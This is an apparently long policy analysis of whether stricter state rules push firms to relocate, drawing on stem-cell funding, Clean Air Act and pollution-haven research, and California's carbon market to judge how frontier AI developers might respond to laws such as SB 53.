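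Moretti and Wilson found that a subsidy raised the number of star biotech scientists in a state by about 15 percent over three years. Tax breaks that cut the cost of investing in research by 10 percent raised the number by 22 percent. Both effects are far larger than the one the two economists later estimated for New York's income-tax cut.

Most of the new stars moved in from other states. Scientists already there became only slightly more productive, if at all, so nationally the subsidies mainly moved talent between states. Total biotech employment in the subsidising states rose by roughly the same percentage as the number of stars, and local businesses such as builders and shops also gained jobs. Moretti and Wilson found mixed evidence on whether neighbouring states lost biotech jobs as a result. Any losses may have been too widely spread to detect.

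The subsidies had little effect on university scientists, who could not receive them. In California, by contrast, CIRM's early money went to universities, and few companies came. In both cases, those who moved were mostly the people the money was meant for.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

University stem-cell scientists needed outside grants to run their laboratories, whereas frontier developers raise money from investors and customers and spend more than any state research agency has. Anthropic spent more on its staff in the first half of 2026 than California's voters authorised for a decade of stem-cell research. A state would therefore struggle to attract a frontier laboratory with grants, though it could still attract a data centre with a tax exemption.

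University AI researchers resemble the stem-cell scientists more than frontier developers do, because they can't afford the computing those developers use. California's SB 53 includes a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, though the legislature still has to fund it. If it did so generously, the same law that regulates frontier developers might also attract academics to the state.

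Stem-cell scientists also had no customers, so Copeland and Jenkins could go to Singapore without giving up any sales. The closest AI parallel to the stem-cell bans would be a rule that applied to research based on where it was done. Even under such a rule, a developer would have far more money than a university laboratory to spend on complying or moving.

The lesson that applies best to AI is that attracting people with money differs from repelling them with rules. Scientists could receive CIRM's money only by working in California, and the agency could aim it at the few people who were ready to move. A rule affects everyone in the state, including people with strong reasons to stay, and those affected can often change their work or find other funds instead of leaving. Moretti and Wilson's 15 percent is therefore a poor guide to how many AI researchers a new regulation would drive out.

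The state also has to keep paying. By June 2020 CIRM had only about $30 million left for grants, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 14* (2020). That November, 51 percent of voters approved another $5.5 billion in bonds, which the office expected to cost $7.8 billion with interest. A state that used subsidies to keep an AI laboratory might have to pay again every decade or so.

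Subsidies could also make the effect of AI rules look larger than it is. Suppose Texas paid a developer to open a laboratory in Austin, and the developer transferred 200 researchers from San Francisco. Opponents of SB 53 would probably blame the law, but the same offer might have worked even if California had never passed it. Massachusetts lost at least eleven stem-cell scientists to California between 2005 and 2008, although it had passed a law to protect their research.

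## Do polluting plants move away from stricter rules?

Stricter pollution rules have kept many new factories out of some American counties, but there is much less evidence that they made existing factories move. Economists have studied the question since the 1980s, using government records on hundreds of thousands of plants. Pollution control is therefore a better-documented case than stem-cell research, and it involves decisions by companies rather than university scientists.

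Pollution rules for factories are usually location-based. A furniture maker that avoided building in a strict county could still sell its tables there. The evidence is therefore useful for predicting the effects of a state restricting AI training or research within its borders, but it is a poor guide to the effects of a market-based law like SB 53.

### Two claims about pollution havens

The idea of a pollution haven drew wide attention in the early 1990s, during the debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement. The agreement put factories in the United States and Canada in direct competition with factories in Mexico, where environmental rules were looser. Critics predicted that polluting industries would move to Mexico, increasing pollution there and eliminating jobs in the other two countries. Taylor (2004) pointed out in *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* that later research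 sometimes confused two different claims.

The pollution haven effect is a fall in a place's exports of polluting goods, or a rise in its imports of them, when it tightens its environmental rules. Economists who study where firms build use the term similarly for investment and output. The pollution haven hypothesis is the stronger claim that polluting industries shift from strict countries to lax ones when countries lower their trade barriers.

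Taylor described the effect as necessary but not sufficient for the hypothesis, so the effect can be real even if the hypothesis is false. Suppose strict rules raise the cost of making steel in the United States by 2 percent, but better equipment and workers lower it by 10 percent. The rules would reduce American steel exports somewhat, but freer trade could still bring steelmaking to the United States.

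The argument over state AI rules is mostly about the effect, which is whether a stricter rule in California would leave the state with less AI development than it would otherwise have. American states already trade freely with each other, so there are no trade barriers to lower. Encina's forecast that "substantial portions" of the industry would close or leave comes closer to the stronger claim, because the rule's burden would have to outweigh most of what keeps developers in California.

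### Why the early studies found little

Until the mid-1990s, most researchers found that environmental rules hardly affected where American companies built. *Location Decisions of U.S. Polluting Plants* (Shadbegian and Wolverton 2010), a review by two economists at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes several of these studies. In one, Timothy Bartik examined new branch plants that Fortune 500 companies opened between 1972 and 1978. He used six measures of how strict each state's rules were and found no consistent sign that companies avoided the stricter states.

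Levinson's *Environmental regulations and manufacturers' location choices* (1996) covered a broader set of industries in a period when the rules were tighter. He used census data on factories that opened between 1982 and 1987, and modeled each firm as choosing the state, among the 48 mainland states, where it expected the highest profit. He then estimated how much each feature of a state changes the odds that a firm will pick that state.

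Levinson also tried six measures of strictness, including published ratings of state laws, the number of staff in state environmental agencies, and what factories spent on pollution control. Large firms' branch plants seemed more sensitive to strict rules than factories in general, but the effects were small and mostly not statistically significant. He also found no evidence that dirtier industries avoided strict states more than cleaner ones did, though they would be expected to if the rules were driving location choices.

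One explanation is that pollution control is a small part of most firms' costs. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the pollution haven effect*, accepted that this could make the effect of stricter rules small but thought it unlikely that there was no effect. They noted that some researchers had found larger effects in less polluting industries, which suggests a problem with the measurements.

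Comparing strict places with lax ones can mislead, partly because they differ in other ways. Becker and Henderson explained in a 1997 working paper, *Effects of Air Quality Regulation on Decisions of Firms in Polluting Industries*, that counties have dirty air partly because they have always been good places to operate factories. For example, a port county with strict rules might attract 20 new chemical plants in a decade when it would have attracted 30 without the rules. A remote farming county with no rules might attract two. Someone who compared the two counties would conclude that strict rules attract chemical plants.

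Industry can also lead to stricter rules. A new factory adds to pollution, which can push a county over a legal limit and bring in stricter rules. The same thing happens with AI. California has the most AI workers, and it probably passed SB 53, one of the strictest AI laws, because an industry that large gets legislators' attention. Its large AI workforce is therefore not evidence that SB 53 attracted workers.

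Surveys of compliance costs have a different flaw, because they cover only factories that are still open. The Census Bureau asked manufacturers what they spent on pollution control, and many researchers used the answers to measure how strict each state was. Suppose a state's rules cost a dirty plant $5 million a year and a cleaner one $1 million. If that expense causes the dirty plant to close, average spending falls from $3 million to $1 million, and the state appears lenient. Becker and Henderson (2001), in *Costs of Air Quality Regulation*, found that estimates from this survey were generally lower than their own.

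A state average can also hide large differences between counties, and a study of all manufacturing mixes oil refineries with bakeries. Both problems make a real effect harder to detect.

In a meta-analysis titled *Environmental Regulations and New Plant Location Decisions*, Jeppesen, List and Folmer (2002) analyzed more than 365 estimates from 11 earlier studies and found that differences in method played a critical role in the results. According to Shadbegian and Wolverton, the estimated effects tended to be larger when researchers followed places over time and when they measured rules by county instead of by state.

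The meta-analysis is a good reason to give Levinson's 1996 result less weight than later studies that followed the same counties for many years. It does not establish the true size of the effect, and Jeppesen and colleagues considered the question largely unresolved.

### A natural experiment in the Clean Air Act

The later work mostly relies on the Clean Air Act, an American law that made rules much stricter in some counties than in neighbouring ones. Under the Act, the EPA sets national limits for common air pollutants. Since 1978 it has judged separately, for each pollutant, whether each county meets the limit. A county that exceeds a limit is a "nonattainment" county, and its polluters face tougher rules until the air improves.

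| Type of plant | County that exceeds the limit | County that meets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| New, large | Must install the cleanest technology in existence, whatever the cost, and offset its emissions by paying for cuts elsewhere in the county | Must install good controls, but regulators consider the cost |
| New, small | Some controls, often with weak enforcement | Almost none |
| Existing | Must usually add affordable controls to old equipment | Almost none |

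This is a natural experiment, in which events outside a researcher's control expose similar subjects to different treatment. Counties moved in and out of nonattainment, so a researcher could compare the same plant under both sets of rules. The rules also applied only to plants that emitted the regulated pollutant. If a recession hit Pittsburgh, its clean plants would suffer too, and a researcher could subtract their decline from that of the dirty ones.

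Wind can also carry pollution hundreds of miles, so a county might exceed a limit even if its own industry had not grown. That partly solves the problem of rules responding to industry. The method would still give a wrong answer if something else, such as foreign competition, hurt polluting industries more in the strict counties than elsewhere.

### New plants

Henderson (1996), in *Effects of Air Quality Regulation*, tracked counties as their regulatory status for ozone, the main ingredient of smog, changed. He found that polluting industries spread out from strict counties to lenient ones. The working-paper version reported that a county gained 7 to 9 percent more heavily polluting establishments once it had met the ozone limit for three years in a row. Henderson counted only the total number of establishments in each county, so he could not tell whether the change came from openings or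 closures.

Becker and Henderson then separated the two, using census records from 1963 to 1992 for four industries that contribute heavily to ozone: organic chemicals, plastics, metal containers and wood furniture. The published version, *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries* (Becker and Henderson, 2000), estimated that nonattainment reduced the number of new polluting plants by 26 to 45 percent.

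That is a large effect, but the rules were also very costly. According to Shadbegian and Wolverton, Becker and Henderson estimated that a typical new plant in these industries could lose 13 to 22 percent of its lifetime value by locating in a strict county. By comparison, five years of the compliance costs assumed earlier for Anthropic come to less than 0.01 percent of the company's value when it went public.

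Part of the burden was delay. Becker and Henderson learned from interviews with regulators and plant managers in Rhode Island that negotiations over a major plant could involve almost weekly meetings for two years. In their 1997 working paper, new plants in strict counties started out 50 to 100 percent larger than those in lenient ones. They suggested that firms were building everything at once to avoid negotiating again for each expansion. If a state required approval for each new training cluster, AI developers might likewise build fewer, larger ones.

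Companies that were already moving a plant also avoided strict counties. In a 2003 study, John List, Warren McHone and Daniel Millimet examined such moves among ozone-producing industries in New York State's 62 counties between 1980 and 1990. Shadbegian and Wolverton report that the flow of relocating plants into a county dropped by more than 50 percent when the county fell into nonattainment. List and his colleagues counted arrivals, so they measured where plants went once their owners had decided to move. The drop doesn't show that half the plants left, and the rules may have had little to do with the decision to move.

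### Existing plants

A company that moves an existing factory to another county has to pay for a building and machinery again. The Clean Air Act gave companies another reason to stay, because it grandfathered old equipment under looser rules than those for new plants. Becker and Henderson found that grandfathering greatly improved older plants' chances of survival. A company might keep an old plant running in a strict county because closing it would mean losing the looser rules.

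A legislature that feared losing AI laboratories could likewise exempt those already in the state. This would probably keep more of them, but it would exempt the developers the rule was meant to restrain. Becker and Henderson concluded that grandfathering had contributed to environmental damage in this way.

Stricter rules can affect a plant even if it stays open. Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, assembled 1.75 million records of American factories from five censuses between 1967 and 1987. He compared the growth of polluting and non-polluting plants in strict and lenient counties. His preferred estimates also accounted for each plant's usual rate of growth.

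In counties that exceeded the carbon monoxide limit, employment at plants that emitted the gas fell by about 16 percent over five years, relative to similar plants elsewhere. The drop was about 5 percent for ozone. The estimates for sulphur dioxide and particulates (fine soot and dust) were not statistically different from zero.

Greenstone also ran a simpler version of the test on plants that stayed open for all five years. Those that emitted carbon monoxide lost about 6 percent of their jobs, compared with about 9 percent when he included plants that opened or closed. Much of the loss therefore happened at plants that did not move.

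A company with several plants can also shift production between them without opening or closing any. Gray and Shadbegian (2002) found that American paper companies allocated significantly less of their production to states with stricter rules. According to Shadbegian and Wolverton, shifts between existing mills accounted for about two thirds of the changes in where these companies produced. An AI developer with laboratories in San Francisco and Seattle could likewise assign its next project to Seattle without anyone counting it as a departure.

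### Counting the same job twice

Greenstone's best-known figure is that strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries between 1972 and 1987, relative to lenient counties. Because the figure compares the two groups, a job that moves from a strict county to a lenient one counts twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. People often cite the figure incorrectly as the number of jobs the whole country lost.

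Suppose two counties each have 1,000 jobs in polluting industries, and one of them adopts stricter rules and loses 100. The difference in jobs between the two counties then depends on where those 100 jobs go.

| What happens to the 100 jobs | Strict county | Lenient county | Measured gap | Strict county's true loss | National loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All disappear | 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
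| Half move to the lenient county | 900 | 1,050 | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| All move to the lenient county | 900 | 1,100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |

For a given loss in the strict counties, the measured gap is largest when all the lost jobs move to other American counties and the country as a whole loses none. Greenstone acknowledged that in this extreme case his estimates would be twice the strict counties' actual losses. Those counties would then have lost about 295,000 jobs.

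He doubted the truth was that extreme. Counties often changed status, so a firm that moved within the country could not count on escaping the rules for long, and steel and paper mills are very expensive to replace. But his data could not show how many of the jobs went to lenient counties, went abroad or disappeared. *The impact of environmental regulation on output* (Gray, 2015) made the same criticism of county studies in general.

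Estimates for new plants have this problem too. If a strict county's new plants fall from ten to eight while a lenient county's rise from ten to twelve, the strict county has 33 percent fewer than its neighbour, but its own count fell by only 20 percent. Becker and Henderson's estimate of 26 to 45 percent may therefore overstate the share of new plants a county loses by becoming strict.

The distortion depends on where the jobs go. If the 100 jobs in the example were spread evenly over ten lenient counties of the same size, each would gain only ten, and the gap would be 110. A comparison of AI jobs in California and Texas after a new law could be badly distorted if most of the departing jobs went to Texas, but much less distorted if they scattered across the country.

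In *Economic Geography and the Efficiency of Environmental Regulation* (2022), Hollingsworth, Jaworski and colleagues tried to account for such spillovers by modelling trade and migration between counties. They found that nonattainment under the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments reduced productivity in polluting industries by 3.5 percent. Ignoring the spillovers would have made that loss look about a quarter smaller. Spillovers can therefore bias estimates in either direction, depending on whether a researcher is measuring jobs or productivity.

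### A new test of the job losses

*Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy* (Cropper, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough recent check on Greenstone's result. It points out that before 1978 the EPA judged whole regions rather than individual counties. If one county exceeded a limit, every county in the same state's part of the region officially failed. Greenstone and others had instead worked out each county's status for those years from pollution monitors.

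Using the official designations, Cropper and colleagues found almost no clear effect on jobs between 1972 and 1976, but a large one from 1978. In the average year between 1978 and 1988, the 433 counties that exceeded the particulate limit had about 525,000 fewer jobs in polluting industries, relative to counties that met all the limits, with a margin of error from roughly 330,000 to 720,000. Those counties had about 3.4 million such jobs, so the shortfall was roughly 13 percent of what they would otherwise have had.

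The total is close to Greenstone's, which is reassuring because the two studies used different data and methods. But Greenstone attributed most of the losses to the ozone and carbon monoxide rules, while Cropper's team attributed them mainly to the particulate rules. The figure from Cropper and colleagues is also relative to lenient counties, so it has the same double-counting problem.

Another version of the test compared pairs of neighbouring counties, one strict and one lenient. Neighbours share a labour market and a regional economy, so the comparison is fairer in that respect, and polluting industries again lost ground in the strict counties after 1978. But a firm could also move most easily to the county next door, so this version may count more jobs twice, as a loss in the strict county and a gain in the lenient one.

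Around 1978, Congress made the rules for new plants much tougher, and the area under strict rules shrank. For particulates, the number of strict counties fell from 2,069, about two thirds of the total, to 433. Cropper and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two changes. Both probably mattered, since a firm has more reason to avoid a tougher rule and can do so more easily when most of the country is exempt. The same reasoning suggests that a costly location-based AI rule would move more work if one state adopted it than if thirty did.

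### Counties, states and countries

State-level evidence agrees with the county evidence but is weaker. Gray (1997), in *Manufacturing Plant Location*, found that states with stricter environmental rules had fewer new factories between 1963 and 1987. He did not fully control for lasting differences between states, so some of that gap may have other causes. Shadbegian and Wolverton add that the effect of state rules weakened in the 1980s as federal rules grew stricter. A strong federal AI law would probably weaken the effect of state AI rules in a similar way.

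The effects are usually smaller between countries. Levinson and Taylor corrected for several of the measurement problems in a study of American trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For the average industry, however, those costs caused extra net imports equal to only about 10 percent of the total growth in trade volume over the period.

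*Do environmental policies affect global value chains?*, a working paper from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that stricter policies had no significant effect on a country's overall trade in manufactured goods. They put the country's dirty industries at a disadvantage and helped its cleaner ones, but these effects were notably smaller than those of lowering trade barriers.

In a US International Trade Commission briefing, *How Can Environmental Regulation Impact Markets and Trade Patterns?*, Farber and Downing (2021) describe the international evidence as mixed. They cite an estimate that stricter environmental policy would reduce output in energy-intensive industries by 4.5 to 6.5 percent, with rising imports causing only about a sixth of the decline. A factory can produce less without its work moving abroad, for instance because customers buy less when its prices rise.

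Newer research has not settled the question. Karlsson (2025) notes that many recent studies support the pollution haven hypothesis, after decades of weak evidence, but that none used a model of trade consistent with economic theory. ProMarket's *Concerns About Green Regulation Pushing Industry to Pollution Havens May Be Overstated* (2026) warns that governments may overestimate the risk in industries that cannot easily move.

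The effects therefore seem to be larger between counties, and probably between states, than between countries. A factory that opens one county over can hire the same workers, use the same roads and sell to the same customers without paying a tariff, so the cost of a rule can determine which site a company chooses. When a factory goes abroad, it faces different wages, suppliers, laws and shipping costs, any of which can easily outweigh the savings on pollution control.

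Some of the difference comes from how researchers measure the effects. County studies often count new plants, which respond quickly to a rule, while international studies often measure total trade, most of which comes from existing factories. County studies also count some jobs twice.

For AI, the county results apply most directly to new data centres, whose owners can often find a similar site across a county line. They probably overstate how likely a laboratory is to move, because a developer escaping a Californian limit on research would have to leave the Bay Area and its pool of researchers, whereas a chemical company could avoid a strict county and stay in the same region.

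## Which firms relocate and which comply?

Companies are most likely to move work away from a strict rule when they would leave little behind and already have a suitable site elsewhere. The cost of compliance is a poor predictor of whether they will move. By these criteria, a frontier developer could easily put its next data centre in another state but would have much more trouble moving its researchers.

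### What predicts a move

Economists call an industry footloose if it can easily change location. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), Ederington, Levinson and Minier tested whether footloose industries react more to environmental rules. For 382 American manufacturing industries between 1978 and 1992, they compared changes in pollution-control costs with changes in net imports (imports minus exports). If foreign goods replace American ones when costs rise, production has in effect moved abroad, even if no company moved a factory.

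Across all industries, they found that a 20 percent rise in an industry's pollution-control costs came with a rise of less than 1 percent in net imports, which could have been chance. They then measured three things that might keep an industry from moving: the cost of shipping its products, the value of its buildings relative to its sales, and how much its factories cluster in a few areas. Cement makers and paper mills have a lot of money invested in buildings, while bicycle makers and book publishers have little.

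A 10 percent rise in pollution-control costs raised net imports by about 3.2 percent for an industry in the most mobile fifth on all three measures, compared with 0.4 percent for one in the least mobile fifth. The cost of buildings explained most of this gap, and clustering had no statistically significant effect.

Ederington and colleagues also expected industries with high compliance costs to be more sensitive to further increases, but found no evidence of this. If anything, those industries reacted less, apparently because the most polluting ones would also lose the most by moving. High compliance costs can still make a move worthwhile, but only if they are high compared with the cost of moving.

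Higher costs of complying with American pollution rules increased net imports from developing countries but not from other rich ones. Rich countries had similar rules, and a company might expect any gap between them to close before it had recovered the cost of moving. Ederington and colleagues suggest that their reasoning applies to any kind of regulation, though they tested it only on pollution rules.

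Clustering can also hide a rule's effect from researchers. Wagner and Timmins (2008), in *Agglomeration Effects in Foreign Direct Investment and the Pollution Haven Hypothesis*, studied where German manufacturers invested abroad. They used a survey in which business executives rated the strictness of each country's environmental rules from 1 to 7. Countries with strict rules tended to have a lot of foreign investment already, which attracts chemical companies because they benefit from being near other businesses. As a result, strict rules did not seem at first to deter German chemical companies.

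Wagner and Timmins found that strict rules clearly reduced new investment in chemicals once they accounted for existing investment. They estimated that if a country relaxed its rules by about the difference between Austria and Slovakia, its yearly chemical investment from Germany would rise by two thirds of a standard deviation, a measure of how much those flows usually vary. They found no such effect for metals or paper, which also pollute heavily, and suggested that those industries are harder to move. The chemical result was weaker when they looked only at developing countries.

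None of this proves that a cluster keeps companies in place when rules tighten. Ederington's team tested that more directly and found no such effect, but their measure of clustering was crude, since factories can also cluster around a mine or a port. For AI researchers, Moretti's evidence on inventors is a better reason to think that leaving a cluster is costly.

Having sites elsewhere makes it easier to shift work. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and compared companies whose plants were in counties with stricter Clean Air Act rules to companies that were less affected. The rules led the regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent. According to a literature review by CEPR, a network of economists, their foreign output in polluting industries rose by 9 percent, and larger multinationals accounted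 for much of the expansion. The companies did not particularly favour developing countries, so they were probably not just looking for the weakest rules.

The companies Hanna studied were all multinationals, so the study can't show how much more likely they were to expand abroad than companies with no foreign plants. It does show that a company can respond to a local rule by growing elsewhere, which doesn't require closing anything at home.

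### California's carbon market

The closest precedent for a location-based AI rule may be California's carbon market, because a single state adopted it and the affected companies could shift work to other states. Starting in 2013, any industrial plant in the state that emitted at least 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year needed a permit, called an allowance, for each tonne. California gave out some allowances free and auctioned others, and companies could trade them. A refinery in Texas needed no allowances, even if the same company owned a refinery near Los Angeles.

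Bartram, Hou and Kim (2021), in *Real Effects of Climate Policy*, studied how companies responded, using 2010 to 2015 emissions reports from 2,806 plants owned by 511 listed companies. Of the 85 companies with a plant in California, 70 also had plants in other states. They compared those companies' Californian plants with their other plants, before and after 2013. To see whether emissions had shifted, they also compared the plants outside California with similar plants owned by companies that had none in the state.

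Bartram's team classified each company by whether it was financially constrained, meaning that it had trouble borrowing or selling shares on good terms. They used six common indicators, including size, credit ratings and payments to shareholders, all measured before 2009 so that the carbon market could not have affected them.

| Change after 2013 | Constrained companies | Unconstrained companies |
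|---|---|---|
| Emissions at Californian plants, relative to the company's other plants | Down about 28 percent | No clear change |
| Emissions at plants elsewhere, relative to companies with no Californian plants | Up 18 to 29 percent | No clear change |
| Total emissions of companies with plants in and outside California | Up about 21 percent | No clear change |

The range in the middle row depends on whether the estimate allows for trends within each industry.

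Bartram and colleagues attribute the difference to how companies choose between projects. A company with plenty of money can pursue every project that is likely to make a profit, so it keeps running its Californian plant if an allowance makes the plant less profitable but still worth running. A company short of money has to choose, so a small change in costs can lead it to choose Louisiana over California. The researchers estimate the cost of the extra allowances for constrained companies at about $20 million, or roughly 9 percent of the average company's tax bill.

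The constrained companies mostly shifted production to plants that did the same kind of work and had spare capacity. They favoured nearby states and states with looser environmental rules. Their plants' emissions per dollar of sales did not change, so the change in emissions came from shifting production. Companies that had previously invested little in research and equipment shifted the most, perhaps because complying would have cost them more.

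None of the companies closed a Californian plant during the study, although constrained companies were more likely to sell theirs. Employment at the constrained companies' Californian plants fell by about 17 percent relative to their plants elsewhere, but it did not rise noticeably at those other plants. Those other plants already had more workers than they needed, so some of the jobs lost in California probably did not reappear in another state.

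This is good evidence that one state's rule can move work within a few years, but the percentages are less certain than they look. The main result depends on roughly 35 constrained companies, about half of the 70 that could shift production. The 21 percent rise in their total emissions is especially puzzling. Moving production between equally clean plants should leave the total about the same, so these companies must also have grown. Constrained companies that could not shift production showed no similar rise, which suggests that the carbon market was a cause, but other differences between the two groups might explain some of the rise.

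### Battery recycling

A tougher American rule on lead pollution did move a lot of battery recycling to Mexico. Recyclers melt down used car batteries to recover the lead, and some of it escapes into the air. Lead damages children's brains, and scientists know of no safe level in their blood. In January 2009 the EPA cut its limit on lead in outdoor air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5.

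Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2021), in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, found that American exports of used batteries to Mexico were steady from 2005 to 2008, then rose fourfold by the end of 2014. The value added by Mexican recycling plants grew by 62 percent from 2003 to 2008 and by 243 percent from 2008 to 2013, while similar Mexican industries stopped growing.

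The pollution harmed babies in Mexico. Tanaka's team compared births to mothers living within two miles of a recycling plant with births to mothers two to four miles away. After the American rule changed, the share of babies with low birthweight in the closer areas rose by about two percentage points, from 9.5 percent. In hospitals that mainly serve poorer families, the rise was nearly five points.

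Most American battery recycling nevertheless stayed in the United States. Ten of the 15 plants operating in 2007 were still open at the end of 2014, and they and a new plant in South Carolina recovered only 13 percent less lead from batteries than in 2007. We can't tell from the battery exports how many companies relocated.

The industry was also unusually easy to move. Cleaning up was expensive for older plants, and used batteries and recycled lead are both easy to transport. Tanaka and colleagues point out that few industries combine high clean-up costs with this much mobility. They cite an estimate that meeting the new limit would cost 14 American plants a combined $9.6 million a year, or less than $700,000 each on average. A frontier developer might spend about as much on the paperwork for New York's RAISE Act, but a recycler sells a cheap metal and has far less revenue to cover the cost.

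### Complying and improving

A company that stays may find a better way of working. In 1995 Michael Porter, a Harvard business professor, and Claas van der Linde argued that a well-designed environmental rule can prompt innovations that offset part of the cost of complying, or even save more than that cost. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. For example, a factory that has to reduce its chemical waste might discover that it had been throwing away expensive materials.

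There is reasonable evidence that strict rules encourage companies to invent cleaner technology, but much less that these inventions usually cover the cost of complying. If they did, many companies would be passing up profits until a regulator forced them to act. This does happen, because managers have limited time and can overlook savings, but a legislature can't count on it.

Evidence from American battery recyclers supports the more modest claim. Lead in the air near the affected plants fell by about 44 percent relative to other monitored areas, while lead production fell much less, so the surviving plants probably became cleaner. In California's carbon market, by contrast, Bartram's team found no improvement in emissions per dollar of sales and no increase in profitability. Their data cover only the market's first three years, which may be too short for a new technology to appear.

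In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, applies a version of the Porter hypothesis to AI. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that companies report faster development under well-designed governance. He also writes that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". This overstates the role of the standards, since both carmakers also had government subsidies and Tesla's early customers were buying a fast car as well as a clean one.

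An AI safety rule might still offset part of its cost. A developer that has to monitor its models for signs of losing control would probably also find ordinary faults, and better security protects its weights from competitors as well as criminals. But a developer could get those benefits without a law. The Porter hypothesis is therefore a reason to expect a rule's net cost to be somewhat lower than its gross cost, but not to assume that it is zero.

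### Leakage

When work moves, some of the harm that a rule was meant to prevent moves with it. As a share of the rule's benefit, this leakage is:

L = increase in harm elsewhere caused by the rule ÷ decrease in harm in the regulating state

Suppose a state's carbon rule cuts emissions there by 1 million tonnes, and factories in other states emit 300,000 tonnes more as a result. Leakage is 30 percent, and global emissions fall by 700,000 tonnes. If the other factories are much dirtier, leakage can exceed 100 percent, which means the rule increases total emissions. Taken at face value, Bartram's results imply leakage above 100 percent among the constrained companies, though not necessarily for the carbon market as a whole.

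How much leakage hurts the regulating state depends on whether the harm crosses borders. If R is the reduction in harm at home, the state's own benefit is:

B = R × (1 − s × L)

Here s is how much a unit of harm produced elsewhere affects the state, relative to a unit produced at home. Smoke that settles near a factory has an s close to zero, so if the factory moves away, the state's air is about as clean as if the factory had closed. Carbon dioxide has an s of one, because a tonne emitted in Texas warms California as much as a tonne emitted in California. With 30 percent leakage, the state keeps nearly all the benefit of its smoke rule but only 70 percent of the benefit of its carbon rule.

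A state that considers only its own benefit can ignore the harm it pushes onto others, as the United States did with lead, but it still has to care about catastrophic AI risk. A model that helped someone release a dangerous virus would threaten Californians whether its developer trained it in San Francisco or Dallas, so s is again close to one.

Leakage seldom causes a safety rule to increase total risk. Suppose a rule on research makes each project that complies 20 percent less likely to cause a catastrophe, and a tenth of the projects leave the state to avoid it. If the projects that leave are as dangerous as before, total risk falls by 18 percent instead of 20. For the rule to increase total risk, they would have to become nearly three times as dangerous. That could happen if they went somewhere with much weaker security, but it is unlikely if they moved from San Francisco to Seattle.

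### The regulatory arbitrage warning

Leakage can happen without any company moving, because a competitor outside a rule's reach can take business from a company the rule slows down. OpenAI (2025) made a similar argument in its March 2025 proposals to the federal government for a national AI plan. According to Sherwood News, it said that one of China's advantages over the United States was its ability to engage in "regulatory arbitrage" because of the patchwork of American state laws.

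Regulatory arbitrage usually means moving an activity to wherever the rules are lightest, but OpenAI used the phrase to mean that Chinese developers gain when American ones have to obey state laws. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI asked for a federal approach that would remove any advantage China got from "overly burdensome state laws".

Some of this concern is reasonable. A Chinese developer selling to Californians is in principle subject to a rule that covers every company selling in the state, but California would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no American staff or assets. In Brazil or Indonesia, an American developer would compete with a Chinese one that had no reason to follow SB 53.

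How much foreign competitors gain from state rules depends on how heavily the rules burden developers. The existing disclosure laws probably give them a tiny advantage, since compliance costs a large developer little. A state that delayed research for several months would give them a much larger one. OpenAI also seems to have become less worried about California's law, which it asked the state to strengthen in August 2026.

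Abiri argues against the broader belief behind such warnings, that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects the three assumptions he says it depends on: that a lead gained by moving fast will last, that safety rules slow developers down considerably, and that being ahead without safeguards makes the country safer.

His best evidence is the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which he reports shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. If competitors catch up that quickly, a country that drops its safety rules gains a brief advantage but takes on a lasting risk. But someone who favours deregulation could draw the opposite lesson from the same figures, because in a close race a country could lose its lead after a delay of a few months.

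Rapid catching-up is also a problem for supporters of state rules. If a state stopped its developers from building a dangerous capability, developers elsewhere might have it within a year, and most of the benefit would be lost. Rules about conduct are less affected. If California makes OpenAI secure its test environments, OpenAI's agents are less likely to escape from them, whatever a laboratory in Beijing does.

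### How frontier AI scores

The table applies the predictors to a large frontier developer facing a location-based rule. "Yes" means that the feature makes a move more likely.

| Predictor | Research staff | Existing data centres | New data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little fixed investment to abandon | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Output is easy to transport | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Little to gain from clustering | No | Mostly | Mostly |
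| Developer already has sites elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spare capacity at those sites | Some | Probably little | Not needed |
| Developer is short of money | No | No | No |
| Similar conditions under lighter rules | Partly | Yes | Yes |

A laboratory's most valuable asset is a team of people who may refuse to move, so the money tied up in its buildings is a misleading measure of how easily it could relocate. By that measure, the predictor that mattered most in Ederington's study, researchers look easy to relocate because they have few heavy machines to leave behind and a company can send their code anywhere in seconds. In the earlier example, moving Anthropic's Californian staff to Seattle would cost about $230 million a year over five years, plus a slightly larger sum in lost productivity.

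The carbon-market study suggests that if California restricted a kind of experiment, a developer would be more likely to move the project to an office it already has in another state, such as Anthropic's in Seattle, than to leave California. Such an office probably has few idle researchers, but a company growing this fast can place new hires there.

New data centres are as footloose as the most mobile factories, because the developer has not yet spent the money, many states can offer a site, and the computers gain little from being near a rival's. The main obstacle is finding enough electricity.

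Developers cannot move a finished data centre, but they can move work from one site to another. If Tennessee restricted training, a developer with sites in Tennessee and Indiana might train in Indiana and serve its customers from Tennessee. Both sites would need suitable chips and connections, but neither would need spare capacity, because training and serving would swap sites. Tennessee would keep its data centre, but its rule would lose most of its effect.

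The largest developers are not financially constrained. Anthropic had $131 billion in hand before it sold shares to the public, and the wealthy companies in Bartram's study did not shift production. This is some reassurance for a state considering a modest fee. But a rich frontier developer can still be short of chips and experienced researchers. It then has to choose between good projects, as the constrained companies did, and could give a project lower priority if a rule made it slower in California.

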